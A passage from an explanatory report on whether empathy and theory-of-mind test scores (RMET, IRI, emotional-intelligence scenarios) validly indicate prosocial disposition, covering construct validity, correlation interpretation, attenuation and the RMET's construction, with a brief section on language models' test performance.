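# The validity of empathy and theory-of-mind tests as measures of prosocial disposition

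## What the tests measure and what is claimed from them

Psychologists use empathy and theory-of-mind tests to measure how well people understand the minds of others and how strongly they respond to others' feelings. Some are questionnaires on which people describe themselves. Others are tasks with right and wrong answers, such as naming the feeling in a photograph or predicting what a character in a story will do. Researchers use the scores to compare groups of people and to study conditions such as autism and psychopathy. People also often treat a high score as evidence of a kind or helpful character. Whether the score supports that conclusion is a question of validity.

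The terms "empathy" and "theory of mind" have no settled definitions. Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, cites Adam Smith, who in 1759 distinguished a quick emotional reaction to another person's experience from the ability to recognise that experience without sharing it. The word "empathy" came later, when the psychologist Edward Titchener translated it from German a little over a century ago. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, collected 43 definitions of it. *At the heart of human communication* traces "theory of mind" to Premack and Woodruff's work on chimpanzees. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, tried to settle the terms with a panel of 45 researchers, but no definition won unanimous agreement.

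### The components of empathy

Suppose Ana, an engineer, learns by phone just before a team meeting that her mother is in hospital. She walks in smiling, says everything is fine and sits down to present her work. Her teammates react in different ways.

Theory of mind, also called mind-reading or mentalizing, is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend or feel. For example, Ben uses it when he works out that Ana is hiding something and believes nobody has noticed, though he doesn't know what the trouble is or how she feels about it. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels, without necessarily feeling it or caring about it. Ruth uses it when she sees that Ana is frightened, though she hasn't thought about what Ana believes. The two ideas overlap so much that 85% of the panel that Quesque and colleagues consulted would replace "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing".

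Ruth also wants the promotion Ana is up for, and decides this is a good day to ask Ana a hard question. The definition allows this. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, gives the example of a skilled negotiator or chess player who imagines the opponent's view to defeat them. Cuff and colleagues mention psychopaths who use their grasp of victims' emotions to manipulate them.

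Omar's stomach tightens as he watches Ana, who is afraid. He has affective empathy, an emotional response to another person's emotion. Cuff and colleagues would call it empathy only if Omar recognises that the fear started with Ana. If he takes it for his own, they call it emotional contagion. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* (Stietz, Jauk and colleagues, 2019) reviews behavioural and brain evidence that sharing someone's emotion and taking their point of view are separate capacities, so Omar may be poor at perspective-taking, which Ben does well.

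Lena finds the strain in the room unbearable and escapes it by going out for coffee. Psychologists call her reaction personal distress, meaning her own anxiety and discomfort at someone else's trouble. The psychologist Eric Stocks, in a comment published with Batson's essay, described research in which unpleasant emotion caught from someone else led people to help only when they had no easier way to get rid of it.

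Tomas feels for Ana and hopes she gets through the hour. This is empathic concern, a warm, other-directed feeling for someone in need, which many writers call sympathy or compassion. Tomas can feel it without being afraid himself. Batson's example is concern for an unconscious accident victim, who at that moment has no feeling to share.

Tomas, however, does nothing. Grace offers to present in Ana's place, but she has noticed nothing and wants the director to see her speak. Ana still gets the hour off. If prosocial behaviour is voluntary action that benefits others, such as helping, sharing, donating or comforting, Grace's offer qualifies, though other definitions would exclude it. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, found that some researchers define prosocial behaviour by its intention, some by its consequences and some by whether society approves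 of it. A private prayer for a sick friend is prosocial if intention is the criterion, but if consequences are, it is prosocial only if it helps the friend. Of 273 articles on the subject in four leading psychology journals, only 70 defined the term.

Isaac drives Ana to the hospital and misses his own train. A prosocial disposition is a stable tendency to act prosocially across situations, even when that requires a sacrifice. Isaac has one if he regularly does this sort of thing for different people, but one afternoon isn't enough to establish that. Even if he has the disposition, we can't infer his motive from it. He may feel great tenderness for Ana, or he may simply think that colleagues owe one another a lift. Batson counts loyalty to a group and commitment to moral principle as motives separate from self-interest and concern for the other person.

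### The main kinds of test

On a picture test, the test-taker looks at a face, or part of one, and picks the word that fits. An item based on Ana's meeting might show a photograph of her eyes above the words *amused*, *apprehensive*, *bored* and *irritated*. The test-taker would get a point for choosing *apprehensive*. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (RMET) has 36 items like this.

Researchers have used false-belief tasks mostly with young children, to test whether they can separate what is true from what a character thinks is true. For example, Ana puts her phone in her desk drawer and leaves for a meeting, and while she is out, Ben moves it to a shelf. The researcher asks the child where Ana will look for it first. A child who answers "in the drawer" has kept track of what Ana believes, rather than reporting that the phone is on the shelf.

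On self-report questionnaires, people rate how well statements describe them. One statement might be "When someone at work is having a hard day, I feel for them", rated from 0 (does not describe me well) to 4 (describes me very well). Davis used this scale for what became the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), which has four sets of seven items covering perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress and "fantasy", the tendency to get caught up in the lives of fictional characters. He deliberately scored the four sets separately. Earlier questionnaires had combined understanding and emotion into one total, and if such a total correlates with helpful behaviour, nobody can tell which of the two was responsible. Someone who panics at another person's distress could also get the same total as someone who responds with warmth.

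An emotional-intelligence scenario describes a charged situation and asks which of several responses is most effective. Suppose Ana comes back from a phone call visibly shaken and says that she is fine. Her manager could question her in front of everyone, carry on and speak to her alone afterwards, make a joke, or tell her to pull herself together. The test's designers would presumably reward the second option. The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* (2025) gives a real item of this kind, in which a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the credit. The best answer is that Michael should talk to his superior. The item is about handling a situation well, and here the best answer benefits Michael himself.

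A test's name is a poor guide to its contents. Davis described the Empathy Test, a 1947 instrument on which people estimated how groups such as factory workers would rank waltzes, polkas and other kinds of music. He thought it more likely to measure general knowledge than empathy.

### From a score to conduct

Ability, feeling, motivation and conduct are different things, and these tests do not measure all of them. Picture tests, stories and scenarios measure ability under favourable conditions, since the tester has just told the person to pay attention to what someone thinks or feels. Questionnaires cover feelings and habits but rely on the person's own description, and neither kind of test involves observing whether the person helps anyone.

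*Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014) distinguishes being able to empathize from being inclined to. Brain imaging suggests that psychopaths respond less than other people when they watch someone in pain, but that the difference shrinks when a researcher asks them to empathize. The paper proposes that inclination may predict helping that requires personal sacrifice better than ability does. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, cite an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) for the claim that self-reported empathy did not always match measured skill, because it reflected people's motivation to empathize. Questionnaires may therefore capture inclination, but people who are motivated to empathize do not necessarily act on it.

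Ruth picks *apprehensive* and scores a point. Inferring from this that she will help Ana requires five assumptions: that she read the eyes, rather than just knowing the word or ruling out the other three; that she can do the same with a living person who is trying to hide the feeling; that she does it when nobody has asked her to; that seeing fear makes her concerned, rather than indifferent, anxious or calculating; and that her concern outweighs the drawbacks of helping. If each assumption held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but each assumption does weaken the inference. A questionnaire score is meant to reflect concern directly, so it requires fewer of these assumptions, but it adds the assumption that people describe themselves accurately.

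There is evidence that several of these steps can fail. How accurately someone reads another person's thoughts can depend on who that person is. Cuff and colleagues cite a study in which violent men read their own wives' thoughts less accurately than those of women they had never met. Concern also depends on who needs help. Batson and colleagues had female students read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg, and varied only who Kayla was. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern was 4.25 when she was a fellow student, 5.42 when she was a small child and 5.22 when she was a dog. People may also feel empathy but not act on it because acting would be dangerous, or, in an emergency, help before they feel any empathy. Concern can even lead people not to help. Batson describes an experiment in which help would bring short-term relief but might do long-term harm, and participants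 whom the researchers had led to feel concern helped less.

### Three claims

People who use these scores tend to make one of three claims, and it matters which.

The most modest claim is that the person is good at inferring what others think and feel. This is a claim about ability, and a good score on a sound test could support it directly. Ben and Ruth would both score well, but we could not infer from their scores how kind either of them is.

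A stronger claim is that the person tends to care, meaning that they usually respond to someone in need with empathic concern. This is a claim about feeling and motivation, so a right answer on a picture test is very indirect evidence for it. A questionnaire gives more direct evidence, provided that it separates concern from distress and that people answer it honestly and with some self-knowledge.

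The strongest claim is that the person will help others even when doing so requires sacrifice. This is the prosocial disposition, and it is presumably what an employer choosing carers or a charity choosing volunteers wants to know about. Supporting this claim requires evidence of how the person behaved on more than one occasion when helping was voluntary and required sacrifice. The claim is the strongest because it implies the most about what will happen to other people, but it does not entail the other two. Someone may read faces poorly and help out of duty, so a low empathy score does not prove that they are unhelpful.

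### What a correlation says about a person

Most of the evidence on these claims is reported as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it, a researcher converts each score to its distance above or below the average for that measure, in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores), then multiplies each person's two distances and averages the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. At 0 the scores have no straight-line relation, and at 1 each can be predicted exactly from the other. A negative value means that people who score high on one measure tend to score low on the other. A correlation does not by itself show that one thing causes the other.

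Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, turned the coefficient into odds by dividing people into a low, a middle and a high third on each measure, assuming that both follow a bell curve. For someone in the top third on a test, the chances of landing in each third on the outcome are these:

| *r* | Top third on outcome | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
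| .15 | 39.4% | 33.2% | 27.5% |
| .25 | 43.6% | 32.9% | 23.6% |
| .50 | 54.9% | 31.1% | 14.0% |

Correlations much above .30 are rare in psychology. Suppose an empathy questionnaire correlates at .25 with later helping, and a charity accepts only applicants who score in the top third on it. Then 43.6% of its volunteers will be in the top third for helping, compared with 33.3% if it chose at random. The charity will also have turned away 56.4% of the top helpers who applied. A correlation of this size can be useful for selecting from a large pool of applicants, but it is a bad basis for telling any one of them that they are kind.

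Correlations also help to show whether the components of empathy really come apart. Shukla and Upadhyay pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants and looked at Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative style of dealing with people. It correlated at −.291 with affective empathy but only at −.089 with cognitive empathy. So manipulative people reported distinctly less shared feeling and hardly any less understanding. (These were questionnaires throughout, so the understanding is the kind that people credit themselves with.)

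Correlations between generous acts provide a benchmark for how strongly a test should be expected to correlate with helping. In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) examined games played for real money by more than 7,000 people in four countries, and found a modest but stable willingness to make sacrifices for the benefit of others. Among 605 Norwegians, the amount a person gave to a stranger correlated at .22 with the amount they put into a common pool. Giving to a stranger and cooperating in a two-player game correlated at only .05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet the tendency lasted. About four months later, Norwegians who had given nothing in the first two games cooperated at a rate of roughly 30%, against about 50% for those who had given part of their money. One generous act is thus a weak predictor of the next, and a test that correlated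 at .2 with a single generous act would predict it about as well as another generous act does.

### Why the question now arises for language models

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, so it can answer written questions. Researchers score and compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Any test with written items and an answer key can become a benchmark with little change.

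Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, tested six models on scenarios like the one about Michael. The models gave the correct answer 82% of the time, against 56% for humans, and the University of Geneva asked in its headline announcing the result whether AI might understand emotions better than people do. A model that recommends talking to the superior has picked the most effective response from a list of four, without giving anything up to do so. This is evidence for the most modest of the three claims, not that the model is empathetic or kind. People may be tempted to infer more because the tests have names like "emotional intelligence", the models write in a considerate tone, and social insight usually comes from someone who also has feelings and a stake in the matter.

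## Setting out the validity argument and the evidence it needs

Predicting from Ruth's correct answer that she will help Ana requires five assumptions. Listing them is the first step in a method that Michael Kane set out in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). Whoever wants to use a score writes down every inference between the test-taker's responses and the intended conclusion, states what each inference assumes, and gathers evidence on those assumptions. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, discusses Kane's example of a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus, a use that rested on seven assumptions. Messick noticed that the list did not address whether strength in one algebra skill should make up for weakness in another, as the single total score allowed. Davis had a similar worry about empathy totals, in which a high score for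 panic could offset a low score for warmth.

A validity argument always concerns a particular conclusion. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Messick likewise held that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, which depends on the respondents and the context as well as the items. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education take the same position in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's main guidance. The 2014 edition, the newest they list, defines validity as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and says that each interpretation should be validated separately.

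The question "Is this empathy test valid?" is therefore incomplete. Even excellent evidence that Ruth reads faces well could leave open whether she cares about anyone, or would give up an afternoon for them.

### The network around a construct

Psychologists cannot observe empathy directly, so they infer it from scores and behaviour. They call an attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of a given construct.

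Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validity for situations that lack an adequate criterion, meaning an outcome that people accept as the thing they want to know about. Where a criterion exists, a tester can correlate the test with it, and the result is the test's criterion validity. If an empathy questionnaire predicts which volunteers turn up on Saturdays, for example, a charity can use it for that purpose without knowing what it measures. But suppose the charity also wants to know which volunteers will be patient with a confused and angry care-home resident, and nobody has correlated the questionnaire with such patience. To use the questionnaire for this, the charity has to assume that some general attribute influences both attendance and patience, and it needs evidence that the questionnaire measures that attribute.

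On this view, saying what an attribute is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect constructs with one another, and some connect constructs with things people can observe. If nothing in the network had observable consequences, nobody could test the claim that a score measures the construct.

Their example is an invented test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. This correlation alone doesn't establish what the test measures. If a researcher claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it might measure academic ambition. But the test also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or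 career aims. We would expect different results if the test measured ambition, so anxiety is the better explanation.

A network for empathic concern would include the more demanding prediction that high scorers on the questionnaire will help more even when they can easily walk away. Distressed people may leave instead of helping, as Lena did. If high scorers help more only when they cannot leave, the questionnaire probably measures personal distress rather than concern.

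When a prediction fails, it is often hard to tell why. Suppose that scores on an empathy questionnaire turn out to be unrelated to donations. The questionnaire may not measure empathy, empathy may not lead people to donate, or the study may have been a poor one, for example because nearly everyone gave the same amount. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to pursue any of these explanations, provided that they test a revised theory on new data. They were stricter with people who use tests to make decisions, for whom negative evidence from a sound study should be a "stop sign" and the burden of proof is on the test. A charity that is choosing volunteers next week, for example, can't wait for psychologists to work out which part of the theory was wrong.

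The network must also be one that others accept. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean assaulting people and another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. The same problem arises with "prosocial", which some researchers define by intention and others by consequences. A questionnaire about kind intentions might be well supported under the first definition but irrelevant under the second.

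Cronbach and Meehl criticised an "empathy" test as early as 1955. In many studies of the time, a judge watched someone briefly and then predicted how that person would answer a questionnaire, and researchers treated accurate predictions as empathy. A mathematical analysis had found that the scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general. For example, a judge who assumes that everybody is fairly cheerful and slightly worried about money will be right about many people without having noticed anything about them individually.

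Psychologists often cite this paper but seldom follow its recommendations. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few of them use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Separating the attribute from the method

Two questionnaires can agree because they measure the same attribute or because they are both questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. They argued that every test combines an attribute with a method, and that its scores reflect both. Reliability, the consistency of a score, is agreement between two measurements of the same attribute by methods as similar as possible, while validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible.

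One of their examples about character is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same qualities. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. Apparently the ratings mostly reflected whether the children thought well of someone.

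The remedy is to measure at least two attributes by at least two methods and to set out all the correlations in one table, a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose that 300 people rate their own mind-reading ("I can usually tell what someone is thinking") and their own prosociality ("I go out of my way to help"). They also do a mind-reading task with right and wrong answers, and a task in which they can give real money to a stranger. These invented results have each measure's reliability in brackets:

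| | Mind-reading questionnaire | Prosociality questionnaire | Mind-reading task | Prosociality task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind-reading questionnaire | (.85) | | | |
| Prosociality questionnaire | .55 | (.84) | | |
| Mind-reading task | .22 | .09 | (.73) | |
| Prosociality task | .10 | .26 | .20 | (.60) |

Campbell and Fiske begin with the correlations between different measures of the same attribute, which are .22 for mind-reading and .26 for prosociality. These should be reliably above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Such agreement is called convergent validity, and there is a little of it here. The remaining checks concern discriminant validity, which means that a test should correlate less with measures of other attributes. The values of .22 and .26 do exceed .09 and .10, the correlations between measures that share neither attribute nor method. But they should ideally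 also exceed the correlations between different attributes measured in the same way, and the two questionnaires correlate at .55. (A further check, whether the attributes relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, needs at least three attributes.)

The largest correlation in the table is thus between two different attributes, and much of it could come from how people tend to answer questionnaires. Some people rate themselves too high on every question because they want to look good, while others rate themselves too low. If this tendency correlates at .6 with each questionnaire score and is unrelated to either attribute, it contributes .6 × .6 = .36 to the correlation. Only the remaining .19 would come from a real connection between mind-reading and prosociality.

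A researcher who had used only the questionnaires would have reported that good mind-readers are much kinder people. The correlation would have been .20 between the two tasks, and .10 between self-rated mind-reading and actual giving. Campbell and Fiske warned about a subtler version of this mistake. A theory may predict that two attributes go together and that a third is separate. If the researcher measures the first two by questionnaire and the third by observing conduct, the results may confirm the theory only because of the choice of methods.

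Tasks have a similar problem. The .20 correlation between the two tasks in the table could partly reflect how seriously people took the session, and a mind-reading task with written answers may measure verbal ability. Campbell and Fiske call the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, an early instrument, the classic case of a test invalidated by correlating too highly with something else. Its subtest on recognising mental states correlated at .47 with an ordinary vocabulary test, but at only .31 with the social test's items on humour and .23 with its items on remembering names and faces. These correlations gave no evidence that the three social subtests measured a separate social ability.

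Correlations with unwanted attributes can also limit how valid a test could be. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test of creativity correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores (.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at .60 with a practical problem that requires some creativity, a tentative estimate is that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but it is more informative than a statement that the test "is valid". Researchers could estimate the same kind of range for a mind-reading test, with vocabulary in place of arithmetic.

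Discriminant evidence is never complete, because researchers can show only that a test differs from the measures they compared it with. A questionnaire on empathic concern that measures something distinct from intelligence might still measure agreeableness or religious observance.

### Where the theorists disagree

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected much of this approach. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Correlations with other attributes are not part of this definition. In their view, researchers should instead study how the attribute affects the score, such as how seeing fear in a photograph leads someone to choose *apprehensive*.

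The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same test. Suppose that people who want to be admired describe themselves as compassionate and also donate when others are watching. A compassion questionnaire would then predict public donations, and someone who looked only at those might conclude that it measures compassion. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition it doesn't, because the wish for admiration produced the answers. Someone who defends the network approach could reach the same conclusion, but only by checking anonymous donations as well. Now suppose that differences in face-reading ability cause differences in scores on a picture test, but the scores don't predict helping. The test is still a valid measure of face-reading by Borsboom and colleagues' definition, and its scores don't predict helping because face-reading itself doesn't.

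The causal definition requires that the attribute exist, and this requirement is most awkward for the prosocial disposition itself. In the Norwegian games that Reigstad and colleagues analysed, generous acts were only weakly related to one another. One explanation is that noise obscures a single, rather weak disposition. Another is that people have several separate habits, such as generosity to the poor and loyalty to partners, and "prosocial" is a convenient label for all of them. Campbell and Fiske include the lack of a single underlying trait among the possible reasons why two measures fail to agree. If there is no single trait, no test could be a valid measure of a general prosocial disposition in Borsboom and colleagues' sense, because no such disposition would exist to cause the scores. A score might still help predict one of the habits, and Cronbach and Meehl accept constructs that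 do little more than summarise a cluster of behaviour. Evidence on how strongly generous acts are related is therefore needed before any test is evaluated.

Researchers separately dispute whether validity includes how people use scores. Messick included it, along with the social consequences of testing, though a bad consequence does not by itself make a test invalid. Suppose a charity turns away applicants with low scores on a picture test. If some of them scored low because they didn't know the English word *apprehensive*, a fault in the measurement harmed them. But if the scores are accurate, whether to turn these people away is a question of policy.

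Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to combining what a score means and whether someone should use it for a purpose, on the grounds that the two concerns are incompatible. Shepard (2016) replies that people design tests with a purpose in mind, so researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses. A careful user needs both kinds of evidence whichever of them is right. Cizek's separation seems more useful for empathy scores, though, because the usual mistake is to treat good evidence that a test measures some social ability as support for using it to pick out kind people.

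### The evidence to look for

The 2014 *Standards* list five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. They also have a chapter on fairness. It helps to consider prediction of conduct separately when judging an empathy or mind-reading score, because the claim about character depends on this evidence and people leave it out most often.

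The **content** of the items should cover the attribute they are supposed to represent. Messick calls a failure to do this construct underrepresentation. Photographs of eyes leave out tone of voice, what the person has just said and what the observer knows about them, all of which Ben could use when he worked out that Ana was hiding something. A prosociality questionnaire with items only about giving money would miss the kind of help Isaac gave when he drove Ana to the hospital. Experts usually judge content by comparing the items with a description of the attribute, so a test is hard to assess if its designers never wrote one.

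Evidence about response process shows how people arrive at their answers. A right answer is evidence of mind-reading only if the test-taker reached it by mind-reading. To check, researchers can ask people to think aloud, record their eye movements or time their responses. In one case that Cronbach and Meehl cite, a navy aptitude test turned out to involve two different abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. When something other than what the test is meant to measure reliably affects the scores, Messick calls the result construct-irrelevant variance. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge, or too easy, as when the wrong options are obviously wrong or the test-taker has seen the material before. On a questionnaire, the main concern is how people decide what to say about themselves. A simple check is to give the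 questionnaire twice, first asking people to tell the truth and then asking them to make a good impression on an employer. If the scores rise a lot the second time, an employer should not rely on them.

**Internal structure.** The items should relate to one another as the theory predicts. In Davis's questionnaire, for example, items within each of the four sets should correlate more strongly with each other than with items from the other sets. If all 28 correlated equally, there would be no reason to keep four scores. However, Cronbach and Meehl point out that high internal consistency can lower validity. Twenty rewordings of "I am a kind person" would correlate almost perfectly but cover very little of what the test is meant to measure.

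**Convergent and discriminant relations.** The score should agree with other measures of the same attribute, ideally ones that use a quite different method, and should correlate only weakly with measures of intelligence, vocabulary and the wish to look good. Researchers might, for example, compare questionnaire scores with ratings by people who know the test-taker well. A correlation between two empathy questionnaires would be weak support.

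The claim about character requires the score to predict voluntary helping that someone other than the test-taker has observed or recorded. If people report their own helping, the study compares two questionnaires, and the problem of shared method returns. The measure of helping also needs checking. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a relaxed patient as "rigid", largely because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to treat such a rating as better than the test. A single donation in a laboratory may be equally weak evidence that someone is generous.

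People sometimes come to trust a test more than the criterion they first checked it against. They first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, and they now trust the thermometer over their hands. This can't fully happen with a test of prosocial disposition, because the disposition is by definition a tendency to act in certain ways. A high kindness score is wrong if the person has spent years refusing to help anybody.

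A test can be used to compare two groups only if it measures the same thing in the same way in both, which is called measurement invariance. Suppose that native and non-native speakers of English are equally good at recognising fear, but fewer non-native speakers know the word *apprehensive*. The non-native speakers will score lower on that item, and the gap will look like a difference in empathy. Researchers look for such items by comparing the answers of people from the two groups who have similar overall ability. AERA's briefing *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing* describes a new chapter on fairness, which includes giving everyone in the intended population access to the test and removing influences on performance that are irrelevant to what the test measures. A test that works well in one population may not work as well in another, so researchers need to repeat these checks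 in each new population.

One kind of evidence cannot replace another. A picture test might have excellent evidence on content, process and structure but still fail to predict helping. That failure would not undermine the claim about ability, but it would leave the claim about character unsupported. Messick allows an argument to omit some kinds of evidence for a good reason, for example when a criterion is too unreliable to be useful. The rest of the argument must then be correspondingly strong, and the conclusion must not go beyond what the argument supports.

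### How unreliability weakens a correlation

Even a sound test can correlate weakly with conduct, because the test scores and the measure of conduct both contain random error. For example, a person may misread a test item, or donate less than usual because they have just paid their rent. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such error, so a reliability of .73 means that 27% of the variation is random error.

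Random errors in the test have no connection with random errors in the measure of conduct. They therefore add nothing to the extent to which the two vary together, but they do increase the spread of each set of scores. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the spreads, so it shrinks. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

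If researchers could measure mind-reading and prosocial conduct without error, suppose the two would correlate at .30. The test has a reliability of .73 and the measure of conduct has a reliability of .60, so the observed correlation would be .30 × √(.73 × .60) = .30 × .66, or about .20. This is the figure for the two tasks in the invented matrix. With these measures, even perfectly correlated attributes would produce an observed correlation of only .66.

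A small correlation should not be dismissed too quickly, because attenuation may have lowered it. But the underlying correlation is not always large, since a correlation of .20 between two highly reliable measures really is small.

### What a correlation of .20 says about one person

If test scores and conduct both follow a bell curve and correlate at .20, someone who scores in the top half on the test has a 56% chance of also being in the top half for conduct, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The formula is ½ + arcsin(.20)/π, with the angle in radians. A manager who compares two randomly chosen applicants and picks the higher scorer as the more helpful would also be right 56% of the time.

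High scores are somewhat more informative. People in the top tenth on a test average 1.75 standard deviations above its mean, and multiplying by the correlation gives their average conduct, about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. That would place the typical member of the group slightly ahead of 63% of the population. But individuals vary around this average nearly as much as people in general do, with a standard deviation of 0.98 instead of 1. About 36% of the top tenth on the test are below average in conduct. For other correlations the results are:

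| *r* | Chance that a top-half scorer is in the top half for conduct | Average conduct of the top tenth by score (standard deviations above the mean) | Share of that top tenth who are below average in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 53% | 0.18 | 43% |
| .20 | 56% | 0.35 | 36% |
| .30 | 60% | 0.53 | 29% |
| .50 | 67% | 0.88 | 16% |

If the correlation is .20, Ruth's manager would learn more about her by asking her last three colleagues than by looking at her score.

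### When to correct for unreliability

Dividing the observed correlation by the square-root term reverses the attenuation, so .20 becomes .30 again. Whether this is legitimate depends on the question.

The correction is reasonable if the question is how two attributes are related, and it can prevent a mistake. Suppose that a short test of concern correlates at .18 with helping and a long test of perspective-taking correlates at .22. If the reliabilities are .50 for the short test, .85 for the long one and .60 for the measure of helping, the corrected correlations are .33 for concern and .31 for perspective-taking, so perspective-taking no longer appears to matter more. Researchers can also estimate such error-free relations within a statistical model, as latent correlations, which Marsh et al. use in an extended version of Campbell and Fiske's framework.

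Selection is different because a charity has to decide using the scores it has, errors included. It can justifiably correct for error in the measure of conduct, because it cares about how volunteers behave in general, not just on the one occasion when they were observed. This raises the correlation from .20 to .26. Correcting for error in the test as well raises it to .30, but that figure describes a perfectly reliable test, which the charity doesn't have. A test publisher who advertises .30 as the test's power to predict helping is overstating it. All percentages for individual applicants should come from the uncorrected figure or, at most, from the .26.

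The correction can also mislead when the reliabilities are wrong, because underestimating them inflates the corrected correlation. With reliabilities underestimated as .50 and .40, the same observed .20 would become .45. The type of reliability also matters. Two rounds of a giving game played five minutes apart may agree closely, but showing a stable disposition requires agreement across weeks and across different kinds of helping. The correction magnifies sampling error along with the estimate. With 200 participants, an observed correlation of .20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .06 to .33, which becomes .10 to .50 after correction, even if the reliabilities are right.

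The correction formula is most misleading when two measures share a method, because it corrects only for random error. A habit of flattering oneself is consistent, so it counts as reliable variation. For the two questionnaires in the invented matrix, the correction raises the correlation from .55 to .65, making it look like a strong relation between the traits even though much of its size came from a habit of answering.

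More reliable measurement improves prediction, which a statistical correction for unreliability can't do. If the extra items are as good as the old ones, doubling the length of the mind-reading test raises its reliability from .73 to .84, but raises its correlation with conduct only from .20 to .21. Averaging four equally good measures of conduct instead of using one raises the reliability of the criterion from .60 to .86 and the correlation to .24. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore usually spend it on observing helping on more occasions rather than on lengthening the test.

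## Checking what the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test measures

Psychologists have used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (RMET) in more than 1,500 studies and translated it into at least 39 languages, according to Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*. The US National Institute of Mental Health endorses it as a "current best option" for assessing how well people understand mental states, but Wendy Higgins, its most persistent critic, wants researchers to stop using it. We now have enough evidence about what the test contains, how it is structured and how people answer it to check whether the point Ruth scored for choosing *apprehensive* shows that she can tell what other people are thinking or feeling.

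### How the test came about

In the 1990s psychologists had few ways to detect whether an adult of normal intelligence had mild difficulty understanding other people, because false-belief tasks were too easy. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues at Cambridge published the first version of the RMET in 1997, with 25 photographs of eyes and a choice of two words for each.

Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) explained in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version* that the original test was too easy. Each item offered two opposite words, such as *concerned* and *unconcerned*, so someone who guessed would get half the items right, and only scores from 17 to 25 were reliably better than chance. People could also answer some items just by checking which way the eyes were pointing. The 2001 version has 36 photographs with four words each. The three wrong words mostly share the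 emotional tone of the right one, so *serious* appears with *ashamed*, *alarmed* and *bewildered*. Scores of 13 or more are now better than chance, and a glossary explains the words.

The test's photographs came from magazines, so nobody knew what the people in them had been thinking. Baron-Cohen and colleagues accepted that there is no objective way to identify a mental state from an expression, so they set the correct answers by agreement among judges. Two of them wrote a target word and three foils for each of 40 photographs and showed these to eight judges. An item passed if at least five judges chose the target and no more than two chose the same foil. If it failed, they wrote new words and tested them with new judges.

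Once a panel of judges had approved all 40 items, the researchers gave them to 122 members of the public and 103 Cambridge students. They kept an item if at least 50% of these 225 people chose the target and no more than 25% chose any one foil, thresholds they described as arbitrary. Four of the approved items failed, including one on which 32% chose the target and 40% chose the same foil.

The correct answer to an RMET item is therefore the one that at least half of a British sample chose in about 2001. On one item kept in the test, 48% of that sample disagreed with the answer key. If most people misread a certain look, someone who read it correctly would be scored as wrong.

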